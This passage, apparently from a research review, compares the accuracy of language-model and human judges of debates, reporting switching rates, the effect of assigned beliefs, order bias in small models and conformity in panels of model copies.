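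Some of the contrast comes from starting accuracy. People in the three debate groups began at 48.5%, so they had much more room to improve than the models did. If they had begun at Claude's 85.3% and switched answers at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 77%, slightly below Claude's final score. This comparison is rough, because people who knew that much would probably have been harder to mislead. Still, Claude switched away from 10% of its right answers, no more than the human judges did. GPT-5.2 switched away from only 1% of its right answers and corrected 43% of its wrong ones.

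To make the models start out wrong more often, the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold a false general belief. Starting from about 50% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points from debate and GPT-4o gained 7, but the other three models changed by less than 2. Claude's answers moved towards its assigned belief, so its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it for good reasons, so a model that ignored the debate may have been following the first instruction.

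Three small models tended to choose whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was 83% accurate when the case for the right answer came first and 42% when it came second. When Gemma-3-4B wasn't instructed to hold a belief, its accuracy fell from 72% before the debates to 48% after them. Averaging over both orders makes the bias visible but doesn't make such a model a useful judge.

Models have benefited more when the debate gave them information they could not have known. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges who couldn't see the story were 76% accurate with debate and 48% without it. Carro and colleagues think this explains why their own results differed, since the facts about supersonic aircraft and black holes were probably in the models' training data. Instructions can also affect accuracy. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their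 human judges, it was 78.5% accurate after debates, compared with 69.8% without those details and 70.1% for the human judges.

Letting models discuss a debate could make them less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49% to 44%.

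The pressure to agree did not favour the truth. Copies in the minority given a true belief abandoned it somewhat more often than copies given a false belief adopted the right answer, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels that mixed different models from 58% to 64%, but lowered the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the difference. Panels of seven copies of the same model were no more accurate after discussion than panels of three.
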